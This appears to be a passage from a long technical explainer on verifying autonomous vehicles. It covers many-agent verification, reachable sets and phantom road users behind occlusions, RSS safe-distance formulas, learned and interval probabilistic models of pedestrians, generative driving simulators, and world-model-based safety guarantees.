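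Verifying several agents together is difficult because their modes can combine in so many ways. In Li and colleagues' example of a two-lane highway, a car has three possible intentions (cruise, switch left, switch right) and four possible tracks, so up to 12 modes. Seven such cars have up to 12⁷ joint modes, almost 36 million. Verse examines only the joint modes that the agents reach from their starting positions. Li and colleagues report that Verse verified a scenario with 7 agents and 37 modes in 90 seconds on a standard laptop. On scenarios with several agents, it was about ten times as fast as another tool, JuliaReach, but its over-approximation was looser, so it may raise more false alarms.

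A decision rule in Verse can refer to "any" or "all" of the other agents, much like the rule for the bridge, but these words range over the finite list of agents in the scenario. A result for seven cars covers larger numbers only if somebody proves a cutoff. Otherwise, adding an eighth car requires a new computation.

This may not matter much for a single junction. If at most ten vehicles fit into the area where they could affect the shuttle, an engineer can run the tool for every number up to ten. The engineer still has to justify the limit and check different starting positions and mixtures of agents for each number. The cruise-control proof avoids this work, but it would be of little use at a junction, where cars cross one another's paths.

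### How many did the sensors miss?

An engineer may also want to know how many agents are likely to be present. Most probabilistic models assign probabilities to the properties of a fixed list of objects, but in an open-universe probability model the number of objects is also random. Brian Milch and colleagues introduced BLOG, an early language for such models, in 2005. Such a model first draws a number of objects, then the properties of each object, and finally the sensor readings that the objects cause. Given actual readings, a program can calculate which numbers of objects are plausible.

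Suppose the number N of pedestrians near a parked van follows a Poisson distribution with mean 0.2. This is the usual distribution for counts of independent, fairly rare events, and gives

P(N = k) = e^(−0.2) · 0.2^k / k!.

The shuttle's sensors detect each pedestrian with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If there are k pedestrians, the sensors miss all of them with probability 0.1^k. The probability that k are present and all go undetected is therefore

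e^(−0.2) · 0.02^k / k!.

Adding this up over all k gives e^(−0.18), or about 84%, as the probability that the sensors detect nobody. Dividing by that total gives the distribution of N once the shuttle has detected nobody:

P(N = k | none detected) = e^(−0.02) · 0.02^k / k!.

This is again a Poisson distribution, now with mean 0.02. At least one undetected pedestrian is present with probability 1 − e^(−0.02), or about 2%. If a shuttle detects no one at 100 such places in a day, on average about two of them will have an undetected pedestrian.

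The same calculation gives 2% for a further undetected pedestrian if the sensors have already detected one. This odd-looking result follows from the assumption that pedestrians appear independently. On real streets, people walk in groups, and some streets are busier than others. If the mean of 0.2 is an average over equal numbers of streets with no pedestrians and streets with a mean of 0.4, one detection shows that the street is busy, and the expected number of undetected pedestrians doubles to 0.04.

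The assumption about the sensors matters even more. If three scans missed people independently, the expected number of pedestrians missed by all three would be 0.2 × 0.1³, or 0.0002. But a van that hides someone from the first scan will probably still hide that person a tenth of a second later, so the expected number stays close to 0.02. If the van hides half of the people behind it, the mean is 0.1 and the chance of at least one undetected pedestrian is about 10%. Designers who find this risk too high can plan as if somebody were always behind the van, which requires assuming a maximum speed at which that person could come out.

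### Searching over collections

Engineers can also let a search program vary the number of objects while it looks for a failure. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, describe an environment by fixed parameters, such as the shape of a track, and by collections of elements, such as the obstacles on it. The number of elements in a collection can vary within stated limits. The upper limit is necessary because a search that could keep adding obstacles would eventually block the track, and every controller would then fail.

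The specification requires the car to reach the end of the track without ever overlapping the track's edges or the area that the obstacles cover. It does not depend on the number of obstacles, so this area may consist of three circles or thirty.

The search starts with one environment and a simulated run in it. It then adds, removes or replaces elements and simulates the car in the changed environment. Repeating this from the new environments produces a tree of environments and runs. If a change affects only an obstacle near the end of the track, the first part of the run stays the same, so the program restarts the simulation at the moment the car's sensor would first have detected the change.

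Elimelech and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that a neural network steered along a winding track. They measured how many environments each method tried before the car failed, and how many control loops it used, meaning calls to the neural network. The table gives averages over 20 searches per method:

| Search method | Environments tried | Control loops |
|---|---|---|
| independent random environments | 182 | 11,564 |
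| genetic algorithm | 194 | 10,030 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 123 | 7,901 |
| tree search, random changes | 135 | 7,192 |
| tree search, best variant | 89 | 4,524 |

The best variant needed 39% as many control loops as random sampling. It used extra information, including a measure of how close the car had come to a collision. The simplest tree search used none of this extra information. It tried more environments than Bayesian optimisation but needed fewer control loops, because it reused the unchanged parts of runs.

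Averages over 20 searches are fairly imprecise. With independent random environments, the number tried before the first failure has a standard deviation about equal to its mean, so the average of 182 has a standard error of about 41. The advantage of the best variant over random sampling is probably real, but smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. All the results also come from one controller on one track.

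Every environment in the experiment contained exactly three obstacles, and the search only replaced some of them with others. Varying the number would have ruled out Bayesian optimisation, which needs a fixed list of variables. It remains to be tested whether the tree search is still efficient when it can also add and remove obstacles.

### Any number of which kinds?

In all of this work, someone first has to supply the kinds of agent and the rules that each kind follows. Emerson and Kahlon allow several kinds, for example any number of programs that read a piece of data and any number that write to it, but each kind needs its own template. A motorway model with templates only for cars and lorries can cover any number of each, but it leaves out other things that might be on the road, such as deer.

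Adding deer to the cruise-control model would take more than another template, because the proof relies on every car entering the lane at a safe distance, and a deer does not do that. Similarly, Fulton and Platzer's safety guarantee for controllers that learn from experience holds as long as the equations describing the environment are accurate.

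## Bounding the behaviour of agents that cannot be seen

The cruise-control proof covers any number of cars, provided that somebody has described how each of them drives and joins the road. A car approaching a parked van has a more immediate problem, because someone may be hidden behind the van. Its designers can assume limits on how people move and work out which parts of the road anyone could occupy in the next few seconds, without listing who might be there. A planned path that avoids all those parts is safe from everyone who moves within the assumed limits.

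### Where a road user could be in two seconds

The reachable set of a road user at time t contains every state, such as a position and a speed, that this road user could be in by then. Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, compute it from a set of possible starting states and a set of permitted accelerations. For someone who starts at position p₀ with velocity v₀ and never accelerates by more than a_max in any direction, the position p(t) satisfies

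|p(t) − (p₀ + v₀t)| ≤ ½ · a_max · t².

Without acceleration, the road user would be at p₀ + v₀t after time t. Acceleration can shift this point by at most ½ · a_max · t², so the possible positions fill a disc around it. A maximum speed limits these positions further.

Koschi and Althoff's default limits for a pedestrian are an acceleration of 1 m/s² and a speed of 2 m/s. Someone who is standing still can therefore be up to 0.5 metres away after one second, 2 metres after two and 4 metres after three. The default acceleration limit for a car is 8 m/s². A car travelling at 10 m/s can be 6 to 14 metres further on after one second, and up to 4 metres to either side. After two seconds it can be up to 16 metres to either side, a range wider than most roads.

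If only physical limits bounded a road user's motion, its possible positions would soon cover the whole road. Koschi and Althoff compute several sets of possible positions for each road user and keep only their intersection. One set uses the acceleration limit. Another assumes that a vehicle stays in lanes for its direction of travel, does not reverse, and drives at no more than 120% of the speed limit. A road user who respects all these limits is in every set, so the intersection still over-approximates rule-abiding behaviour.

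With O(t) for the area that someone could occupy at time t, the car's plan passes if

O_car(t) ∩ O_i(t) = ∅ for every road user i and every t up to the planning horizon.

O_car includes the car's possible deviations from its plan. The program computes the sets for whole intervals of time because checks at separate instants could miss a collision that happens between those instants. Althoff and Dolan had already tried such checks in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University (*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, 2014).

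### An imaginary road user at every edge

The car doesn't know the position of a road user hidden behind a van, but anyone who comes out must cross the border of the area the car can see. Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, therefore place one hypothetical vehicle on each stretch of this border where a relevant lane comes into view. Its starting state is a set that includes every point on the stretch and every speed and heading within stated limits. This one vehicle represents all the vehicles that might come out there, including those further back, because they can't get as far in the same time.

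Koschi and Althoff call these hypothetical road users phantoms, and also include pedestrians, cyclists and stationary vehicles. In their simulation of a Munich intersection, the car's view extended 33 metres at most, with part of it blocked by two other vehicles and a cyclist. The program created three moving phantom vehicles, two phantom cyclists and 24 stationary obstacles.

Koschi and Althoff make a strong assumption about the sensors by defining the field of view as the area in which the car is guaranteed to detect every other road user. If the sensors miss a person in plain sight, the program has neither a detection nor a phantom at that spot.

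The model also assumes that no agent first appears in the middle of the visible area. But people do, for instance when they come out of a front door, so Koschi and Althoff suggest adding each door in the map as an extra source of pedestrians. A mattress that slides off the roof rack of a visible car also breaks the assumption. Although the modeller no longer has to list the agents, they still have to list the places agents can come from.

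### How fast past a parked van?

Suppose a car needs 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². A pedestrian may step out from a hidden area d metres ahead, directly into its path. The car can stop in time if its speed v satisfies

0.3v + v²/12 ≤ d.

For d = 12 metres, this gives a maximum of about 10.3 m/s. The limit changes with the hidden distance as follows:

| Distance to the hidden area | Highest safe speed |
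|---|---|
| 1 m | 2.1 m/s (8 km/h) |
| 3 m | 4.5 m/s (16 km/h) |
| 6 m | 6.9 m/s (25 km/h) |
| 12 m | 10.3 m/s (37 km/h) |
| 24 m | 15.3 m/s (55 km/h) |

As the car approaches the van, d shrinks towards zero and so does the permitted speed. Taken literally, the rule would make the car almost stop beside every parked vehicle.

The calculation is too strict because it leaves out the distance the pedestrian must cover to reach the car's path. If the car passes the van with 1.5 metres to spare, a pedestrian who emerges at 2 m/s needs 0.75 seconds to cover that distance. The car can stop within that time if it drives no faster than 6 × (0.75 − 0.3) = 2.7 m/s, or about 10 km/h. If the modeller assumes instead that hidden pedestrians start from rest and accelerate at 1 m/s², they need 1.73 seconds, and the car may drive at up to 8.6 m/s (31 km/h).

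A single assumption about hidden pedestrians thus determines whether a car crawls or keeps up with slow traffic. Koschi and Althoff cautiously assume that a phantom pedestrian can start at any speed up to the maximum, in any direction. Even this assumption excludes a child who runs out from between two cars at 4 m/s.

### The gap to the car in front

For cars in plain view, designers can calculate the necessary distance directly. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposes rules for this called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). No car can stop its neighbours from swerving into it, so RSS requires only that a car never cause an accident. The rules express the legal duty to take reasonable care as formulas.

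The simplest formula concerns two cars in one lane, and makes the same worst-case calculation as the cruise-control proof by Loos and colleagues. The minimum gap is

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a_accel·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_accel)² / (2·a_min) − v_f² / (2·a_max),

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front car, ρ is the response time, a_accel the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, a_min the braking it is sure to achieve afterwards, and a_max the hardest braking expected of the front car.

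Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a_accel = 2, a_min = 4 and a_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s before it responds. It then needs another 55.1 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 25 metres. The gap must therefore be at least 40.4 metres, or about two seconds of driving.

RSS adds a division of responsibility to this calculation. When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must start braking within ρ seconds, at a rate of at least a_min. If it does, it never hits the front car from behind. A car can work out its proper response to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove the part of RSS that concerns movement along the lane, and translates the verified model into Python code for simulations.

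Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than a_max. If it brakes at 10 m/s² in the example, it stops in 20 metres instead of 25. A rear car that does no better than the formula assumes needs 5 metres more than it has to stop, and hits the front car at 6.3 m/s (23 km/h). Raising a_max to 10 m/s² would increase the required gap to 45.4 metres. With no limit on the front car's braking, the gap would be 65.4 metres, as if the car ahead were already stationary, and normal traffic could not flow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set reasonable values.

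### What counts as reasonably foreseeable

In April 2022 IEEE published a standard on such limits, IEEE 2846, which sets out a minimum list of assumptions about other road users that a safety model for automated driving has to consider. Its key phrase is "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) explains the phrase through the question of whether a driver really allows for someone jumping sideways into the road at any moment, or relies on experience of what people tend to do.

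The listed assumptions still need numerical values. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (IEEE 3321-2024) describes ways to find values that suit the type of scenario, the road and the objects present. IEEE has since approved 2846a-2025, an amendment to the 2846 standard.

Specialists can differ widely on these values, even within one research group. Three experiments from a group at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) limited a pedestrian's acceleration to 0.6, 1 and 2 m/s². Starting from rest, the pedestrian could therefore move at most 0.3, 0.5 or 1 metre in the first second. Each value may suit its own setting, but a regulator can only judge that if the developer has written it down. Anyone can then compare it with measurements of how people move.

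### Checking each plan before the car follows it

In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff propose online verification, which checks only the situation that the car is in and repeats the check throughout the drive. They estimate that verifying the car's behaviour in every traffic situation before it goes on sale would mean checking about 10⁸² situations, even with only ten other road users, five lanes and 20 possible values for each variable.

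In each cycle, a program computes the reachable sets of the other road users. It takes the first part of the path proposed by the car's ordinary planning software and attaches an emergency manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop or swerving onto the hard shoulder. If the combined path avoids all the sets, the car may follow the first part. If the program finds no such path, the car carries out the emergency manoeuvre from the previous cycle, which has already passed the check. A car that starts with a verified manoeuvre therefore always has one available, as long as the assumptions hold.

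The ordinary planner needs no proof of its own, so a manufacturer can update it or replace it with a neural network. In November 2018, Koschi and Althoff tested this on a BMW in a car park. They gave the car a fixed path at 2 m/s that ignored pedestrians. When a person blocked the way, the check failed and the car stopped in front of them. A few seconds later, after the person had walked off, the car obtained a new verified plan.

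The group's main study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020. According to TUM's *The accident preventers* (2020), Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff built virtual traffic scenarios from data they recorded while driving in Munich, and looked three to six seconds ahead. Althoff reports that the software prevented accidents, brought the car to a safe stop in emergencies, and did not reduce driving performance. Tech Briefs, a magazine that interviewed the team, adds that the car made only safe movements even when its planner ignored other traffic. These are the developers' own conclusions, based on simulations that modelled other road users on recorded traffic.

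Koschi and Althoff also tested the prediction software on public roads, driving a 17 km route between Munich and Unterschleißheim four times on March 13, 2019. In 29,818 planning steps, the program made predictions for 163,715 detected road users and 211,863 phantoms. That is five or six detected road users per step, so the totals probably count the same people and vehicles many times. The prediction took 9.86 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 12 milliseconds because other software sometimes kept the processor busy.

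A safe path existed in all but a few situations. However, the team calculated these paths after the drives because it had no permission to let the software steer, so the results don't show how other drivers would have reacted to a car following these paths, or how fast that car would have progressed. The program also treated the field of view as a rectangle of 100 by 60 metres with nothing hidden inside it. All the phantoms stood at its edge, so the drives did not test what happens when something closer, such as a parked van, blocks the view.

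### Too cautious to drive

Critics argue that worst-case limits make a car overcautious, and the people who use such limits largely agree. Pek and colleagues note that the unsafe regions can grow quickly over a long horizon and eventually block the whole road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that a car that drives too defensively confuses human drivers and holds up traffic.

One answer is to verify the car's plan only a short time ahead. A plan that looks unsafe over ten seconds often becomes safe a moment later, when the car has seen what the other agents did. Until then, the car needs only a path for the next second or so and somewhere to stop.

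Traffic rules shrink the reachable sets much further. Koschi and Althoff assume that drivers who merge leave a safe distance, which removes the space directly in front of the automated car from those drivers' sets. They report that this left enough room even on multi-lane roads. In one of the situations where no safe path existed, the map lacked right-of-way rules, so the program had to allow for an oncoming car turning across the automated car's lane.

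A car can also use what it saw earlier. Suppose that one second ago it could see the space behind a van, and the nearest place where anyone could have been hiding was 6 metres from the road. At 2 m/s, that person could have come 2 metres closer, so the phantom should be placed 4 metres from the road instead of at the edge of the van. *Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking* describes such a method, which lets a car drive more efficiently while keeping the guarantee.

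*Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) refines this idea by keeping a hypothetical vehicle only if it could have stayed hidden in all the earlier observations, given the map and how such vehicles move. It then searches for the most dangerous thing the remaining vehicles could do. *Don't double it* (2026) instead trains a neural network to predict whether hidden places contain a car, a pedestrian or a bicycle. Such predictions can make an autonomous car less hesitant, but a pedestrian may still step out from a place where the network considered one unlikely.

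### What the traffic rules cost

A proof that relies on traffic rules is conditional, like one that relies on an operational design domain. It shows that the car does not cause a collision if everyone else respects the limits and the rules. Koschi and Althoff call this legal safety. When someone breaks a rule, the proof no longer applies, and a passenger may be hurt in a crash that was not the car's fault.

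The drives near Munich give some idea of how often the assumptions fail. The program loosened a limit whenever its data showed that a road user had exceeded it:

| Assumption | Share of detected road users of that type |
|---|---|
| pedestrian accelerates at no more than 1 m/s² | 6.91% |
| pedestrian moves at no more than 2 m/s | 5.83% |
| motor vehicle drives at no more than 120% of the speed limit | 0.21% |
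| motor vehicle does not reverse | 2.01% |
| motor vehicle keeps to the permitted lanes | 2.27% |
| cyclist keeps to the permitted lanes | 31.07% |

Koschi and Althoff attribute most of these cases to inaccurate measurements and gaps in the map, such as a missing lane for a cyclist, but some were real violations. For pedestrians who moved faster than the limit, the program raised it to 3.39 m/s on average, a jogging pace.

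The method protects against people who break the rules mainly by loosening the limits. CommonRoad's *SPOT*, the website of the group's prediction tool, explains that the tool drops an assumption for an individual road user as soon as it detects a violation. That road user's reachable set then grows, which leaves the automated car less room.

Dropping an assumption when an agent violates it helps if the violation is visible early enough. A model that confines pedestrians to pavements and crossings would have excluded the woman in Tempe, but the car would have had ample time to stop if it had dropped that assumption when its sensors first detected her on the road. A driver who swerves from one metre away reaches the car half a second later, so the larger set of possible behaviours comes too late to help.

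The tool can't detect a violation by a hidden road user until that user appears. Orzechowski and colleagues disregard hidden vehicles in lanes that have to give way, so their model does not include an unseen driver who is about to run a stop sign. They also leave out extreme speeding, since the speeding driver would be to blame for a crash.

The designers can only protect the car from such drivers by widening the assumed limits for everyone in advance. Suppose a car needs three seconds to cross a side road with a speed limit of 50 km/h. If hidden cars drive at 60 km/h at most (120% of the speed limit), the crossing car has to see 50 metres along the road. To allow for someone driving at 90 km/h, it has to see 75 metres. The simulated car in Orzechowski and colleagues' experiments had a sensor range of 50 metres, so it could never cross under the wider assumed limit.

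## Learning the behaviour of agents from data

If an environment model only sets a maximum speed for hidden cars, an autonomous car waiting at a side road must always allow for one driving that fast, however rare that is. A model learned from recordings of real traffic can estimate how common different behaviours are, which can make the car less cautious. But a proof that uses such a model depends on estimates from a finite amount of data.

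### A template, a fit and an update

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry suggest three steps for modelling people. Experts first choose a template, which fixes the form of the model and the features it may use, such as a driver's speed and the distance to the next obstacle. A learning algorithm then fits the template's parameters to data collected before release, and designers use the fitted model for verification. Once the system is in operation, it keeps updating the model from the behaviour of the people it meets.

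In 2014 Sadigh, Seshia and others tried the first two steps with people in a driving simulator. Their template was a Markov chain, a list of states with probabilities of moving from each state to the next. The probabilities depended on whether the driver was attentive or distracted and whether there was an obstacle ahead. In a simulator, researchers can repeatedly distract a driver in front of an obstacle without hurting anyone, but because drivers know they are safe, they may take risks they would avoid on a road.

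For the third step, the system can do more than watch. In later work, Sadigh and colleagues had an automated car edge towards a human driver's lane and infer from the reaction whether the driver was paying attention. Suppose 20% of drivers are distracted, and that an attentive driver responds to such a nudge by slowing down with probability 0.9, a distracted one with probability 0.3. If the driver does not slow down, the probability that this driver is distracted rises from 20% to

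0.2 · 0.7 / (0.2 · 0.7 + 0.8 · 0.1) ≈ 64%.

After three ignored nudges, the model gives a probability of about 99% that the driver is the less responsive of its two kinds, and a chance of roughly 31% that the driver will slow down at the next nudge. If the driver has fallen asleep, the true chance is zero, but more data can't correct the estimate to zero because the template has no third kind of driver who never responds.

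### Copying an environment from its logs

An engineer can also learn the environment's response to the system directly from test logs. Shin, Shin and Bae (2022), in *Environment Imitation*, do this with imitation learning, a family of methods that normally copies an expert's decisions from recorded examples. They treat the environment as the expert. The algorithm learns a function

δ : S × A → S,

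which takes the current state of the environment and the system's action, and returns the next state. (Here S is the set of states and A the set of actions.) For a robot vehicle that keeps to its lane, the state is the distance from the centre of the lane and the action is the steering angle. With δ in place of the road, the engineer can rerun the controller as often as a statistical test requires. Shin and colleagues report that less than 30 seconds of logs could be enough for an accurate model.

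It is not enough for δ to be nearly right at each step, because each prediction becomes the input to the next. Suppose every prediction adds an error of 1 cm, and every step multiplies the error already present by λ. After T steps the total is

(λ^T − 1) / (λ − 1) centimetres.

If the controller damps errors by steering back to the centre, λ might be 0.9, and the total error never exceeds 10 cm. With λ = 1.1, it reaches 164 cm after 30 steps. Shin and colleagues therefore compare simple copying, which learns from one pair of state and action at a time, with a method that also trains on the model's own simulated runs. That method uses a second neural network to distinguish simulated steps from recorded ones, and rewards the model for simulated steps that the second network classifies as recorded.

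They also suggest reusing the learned model to test new versions of the controller that have never run in the real environment. The model would then have to predict responses to actions that may be missing from the log. For a robot alone on a track, the missing responses depend mostly on friction and geometry. When people are present, the log shows only how they reacted to the old controller. If the new one passes them more closely, they may step back, freeze or complain to the operator. The formal framework also assumes that no third factor interferes with the robot and its environment. An engineer can ensure this in a test area but not in a street.

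### Keeping the doubt in the model

Suppose recordings suggest that a pedestrian waiting at the kerb has a 2.5% chance of stepping out in any given second. A verifier treats this number as exact, although recordings from a different afternoon might have given 2% or 4%. In *Polynomial-Time Verification of PCTL Properties of MDPs with Convex Uncertainties*, Puggelli, Li and colleagues (2013) use a set of possible values in the model instead of a single number.

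They start from a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states and, for each state, a set of available actions. Each pair of state s and action a comes with a probability distribution over the next state. The choice of action is free, like the choices in the device-driver model, and the next state is random. Puggelli and colleagues replace the single distribution with a set F(s, a) of distributions. In an interval MDP, every transition has a lower bound l and an upper bound u, so

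F(s, a) = { f : l(s′) ≤ f(s′) ≤ u(s′) for every s′, and Σ f(s′) = 1 }.

After an action is chosen, an imaginary opponent called "nature" now picks a distribution f from F(s, a), and the next state is drawn from f. The verifier looks for the highest and lowest probability of a violation over all choices of actions and distributions.

For the waiting pedestrian, let the probability p of stepping out in any one second lie between 0.01 and 0.05. The verifier works backwards from the end. With no time left the risk is zero, and with k seconds left the highest risk is

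V(k) = max over p of [ p + (1 − p) · V(k − 1) ].

Replacing "max" with "min" gives the lowest risk:

| Seconds left | Lowest risk | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 5.00% |
| 2 | 1.99% | 9.75% |
| 3 | 2.97% | 14.26% |

Over three seconds, the risk that the pedestrian steps out is therefore between about 3% and 14%. If the specification allows at most 15%, the verifier accepts the design. If it allows 10%, the verifier rejects the design because p could be as high as 0.05, but better data might rescue it, since any p up to about 0.034 would pass. If it allows only 2%, more recordings can't help as long as p stays within the interval, because even p = 0.01 gives too high a risk. When the verifier reports both ends of the range, the engineer can see whether to collect more data or change the shuttle.

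Whether stepping out leads to a collision depends on the shuttle's distance, speed and braking. A full model would also include these in each state, but the calculation would stay the same.

The interval model lets p take a different value at every step, even if in reality p is a fixed number that nobody knows exactly. This doesn't affect the three-second risk, which is highest when p is 0.05 at every step. It does affect the risk that the pedestrian steps out in the second second and not before. With a fixed p, that risk is at most 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75%. If p can be 0.01 in the first second and 0.05 in the next, the maximum rises to 0.99 × 0.05, or 4.95%. The interval model therefore overestimates the maximum risk slightly. The error can be much larger in a model with many pedestrians who all behave alike, for example because there is a school nearby.

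### Tighter sets than intervals

Intervals can also give overly cautious results when a state has several possible successors. Suppose that each second the pedestrian walks out with a probability between 0.01 and 0.04 and runs out with a probability in the same range. In the worst case, both probabilities are 0.04, which gives a risk of 8% per second and 22% over three seconds. The recordings may show that the two probabilities add up to at most 0.06, but not how that total is divided between them. Adding the condition "walk + run ≤ 0.06" then reduces the worst-case risk over three seconds to 17%.

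The set is then no longer a box, but it is still convex, meaning that any mixture of two permitted distributions is also permitted. Puggelli and colleagues allow convex sets of several shapes. One shape, the likelihood region, comes straight from counts. If h(s′) is the number of times the recordings show a transition to s′, the region contains every distribution f with

Σ h(s′) · log f(s′) ≥ β,

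or in words, every distribution under which the recorded counts are not too improbable. The number β says how improbable is too improbable.

Earlier methods for interval MDPs built an ordinary MDP with one action for each corner of the set of allowed distributions, and the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of states. Puggelli and colleagues use convex optimisation to find the worst distribution without listing the corners, and prove that the computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the model. For formulas with a deadline, such as "within three seconds", it also grows in proportion to the number of steps allowed. In their two case studies, both of communication protocols, a small uncertainty in the probabilities changed the verification results significantly.

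The method requires any transition with probability zero under one distribution in the set to have probability zero under all of them. This matters a good deal in an open environment, because the intervals express uncertainty only about how often the listed events happen. For example, a model in which the pedestrian can wait, walk or run assigns zero probability to the pedestrian's dog running out alone, however wide the intervals are.

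### Where the bounds come from

If people stepped into the road 10 times in 400 seconds of waiting, the estimated probability of stepping out would be 2.5% per second, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2% to 4.6%. This interval assumes that the 400 seconds are independent. If they come from 20 people who each waited 20 seconds, in one town on one dry morning, the true uncertainty is larger, and these counts are not enough to calculate it.

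In a model with 100 such intervals, each has a 5% chance of missing the true value, so on average five of them will. To be 95% sure that all 100 are right, the engineer can compute each at 99.95% confidence, which makes the intervals wider and the verifier's answer more pessimistic. The proof is exact, but it assumes that every interval contains the true value, and a report that gives only "at most 14%" omits the level of confidence in that assumption.

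If engineers can assign a probability distribution to the unknown parameters, or at least draw samples from it, they can keep each parameter at one value for a whole run. Badings (2025) develops verification methods of this kind for Markov models, without assuming a shape for the distribution. The simplest version is to draw N sets of parameters, verify the model for each, and see whether all pass. If a share ε of all parameter sets would fail, the chance that all N sets pass is (1 − ε)^N. With N = 459 and ε = 1%, that chance is just under 1%. So after 459 passes, the engineer can be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of parameter sets fail. However, the 459 sets must come from the right distribution, which is hard to determine for a street nobody has driven yet.

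The bounds change as the system learns in operation. If new data narrow the interval for the pedestrian from 0.01–0.05 to 0.02–0.04, the old proof still holds, because it covered every value in the wider interval. If the new interval reaches 0.07, the proof no longer covers the pedestrian, and the shuttle needs to be verified again or to run in a more cautious mode until it is.

### Simulators that generate the road

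Developers have also begun to train models of whole driving environments, including their appearance, on video. In March 2025 Wayve, a British maker of driving software, published GAIA-2, which generates matching images for several car cameras. Wayve trained it on drives in Britain, the United States and Germany. Nvidia had released its Cosmos models in January 2025, after training them on about 20 million hours of video covering many subjects besides driving. In February 2026 Waymo presented a simulator built on Genie 3, a general video model from Google DeepMind. Waymo adapted the model to generate lidar data as well as camera images.

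Engineers can control such simulators with a text description, a road layout or the driving commands of the car under test. For example, they can ask for snow or for a car that cuts in. Waymo showed scenes with a tornado and an elephant, which its cars have presumably never recorded. An engineer who writes scenarios by hand would need to create a class and a 3D model for the elephant, so these simulators save a lot of work.

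Checking whether a scene looks right is easier than checking whether the things in it behave correctly. Nvidia's researchers compared generated videos of simple moving objects with a physics simulation, and did not find that larger models followed the physics better than smaller ones. The tornado and elephant scenes show that Waymo's simulator can produce a wide range of scenes, but they do not measure how closely its road users resemble real ones.

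*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, argues that predictive accuracy alone is not enough to show that a learned world model is safe, because errors in observation, memory or dynamics can lead to unsafe decisions. For the waiting pedestrian, a model that always predicts "still waiting in one second" is right at least 95% of the time but puts the risk at zero. A simulator with a memory error can lose track of someone who walks behind a van and still predict nearly every pixel of the next few seconds correctly.

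An object that no test car has filmed may still appear in the training data of a general video model. That data probably includes nature films with elephants, so the model can generate an elephant with the right shape and gait. But there may be no film showing whether an elephant stops, charges or walks on when a quiet electric car approaches at 40 km/h. The model will still generate a reaction, and a person watching it has little to compare it with. A mattress's behaviour is easier to generate correctly because it doesn't react to cars, though it still has to slide and tumble like a real one at 100 km/h.

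An engineer can try describing something absent from all the data in the prompt, but someone has to think of it first. People therefore still have to list the kinds of situation to test, in prompts instead of a scenario library. Without a prompt, the simulator mostly generates ordinary traffic, which is what it learned from.

These simulators are useful for finding failures, because an engineer can look at a failed run and judge whether it could happen. They can't replace E in a proof, because a generative model produces one run at a time and nobody has shown that the runs it can produce include everything that can happen on a real street.

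### Learned models with a measure of their own error

A learned model would be more useful to a verifier if it came with a bound on how far it may be from the real environment. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes a research programme in which an agent learns a predictive model together with a simplified version that a verifier can analyse, and keeps estimating the error between model and environment as it gathers data. The agent changes its behaviour only where the verifier can still certify the result.

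Delgrange gives the example of a warehouse delivery robot trained mostly in the main corridor. The robot finds a shortcut that looks faster, and its model predicts no collisions there. But forklifts use the shortcut, and the robot has hardly ever been in it. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified because too little data covers it. If a corridor is blocked, a language model would draft a small formal model of the new situation, a verifier would check it and return counterexamples, and the robot would try out the corrected version and collect more data.

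I think the shortcut is the easier case, since the robot can tell from its records that it has rarely been there. Suppose instead that the forklifts start using the main corridor. The robot has thousands of hours of data on that corridor, all from before the change, so its error estimate stays low until something goes wrong or a sensor detects a forklift. Delgrange acknowledges that current methods fall short of this vision. Existing error estimates often assume that the data always come from the same distribution or that the agent has explored everything, and neither assumption holds for an agent that keeps changing what it does.

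### Certifying an AI system against a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Seshia and colleagues, 2024) argues that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, and that developers should supply a quantitative guarantee. This requires a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, the same parts as in S ∥ E ⊨ Φ, but with E extended to everything the AI's output might affect. The verifier may return a proof or an upper bound on the probability of harm. In one version, a "gatekeeper" checks each output before it takes effect, so the AI can remain a black box.

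Dalrymple and colleagues sort world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The right-hand column adds illustrations from driving:

| Level | World model | For example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none, only assumptions hidden in the training data | a driving network trained on recorded trips |
| 1 | a trained black-box simulator | a video generator for streets |
| 2 | machine-learned causal models, tested against models that people made | a learned driver model compared with published ones |
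| 3 | causal models that human experts have fully audited | a scenario program that experts have checked line by line |
| 4 | models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | a braking model derived from mechanics |
| 5 | none, because the specification covers all possible worlds | "never command more than a set braking force" |

A system can combine a strong model of its own hardware with a weaker model of the people around it. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both understandable and highly accurate. They suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check them all. This keeps the model understandable, but as with the reachable sets in traffic, a larger set leaves the system fewer permitted actions.

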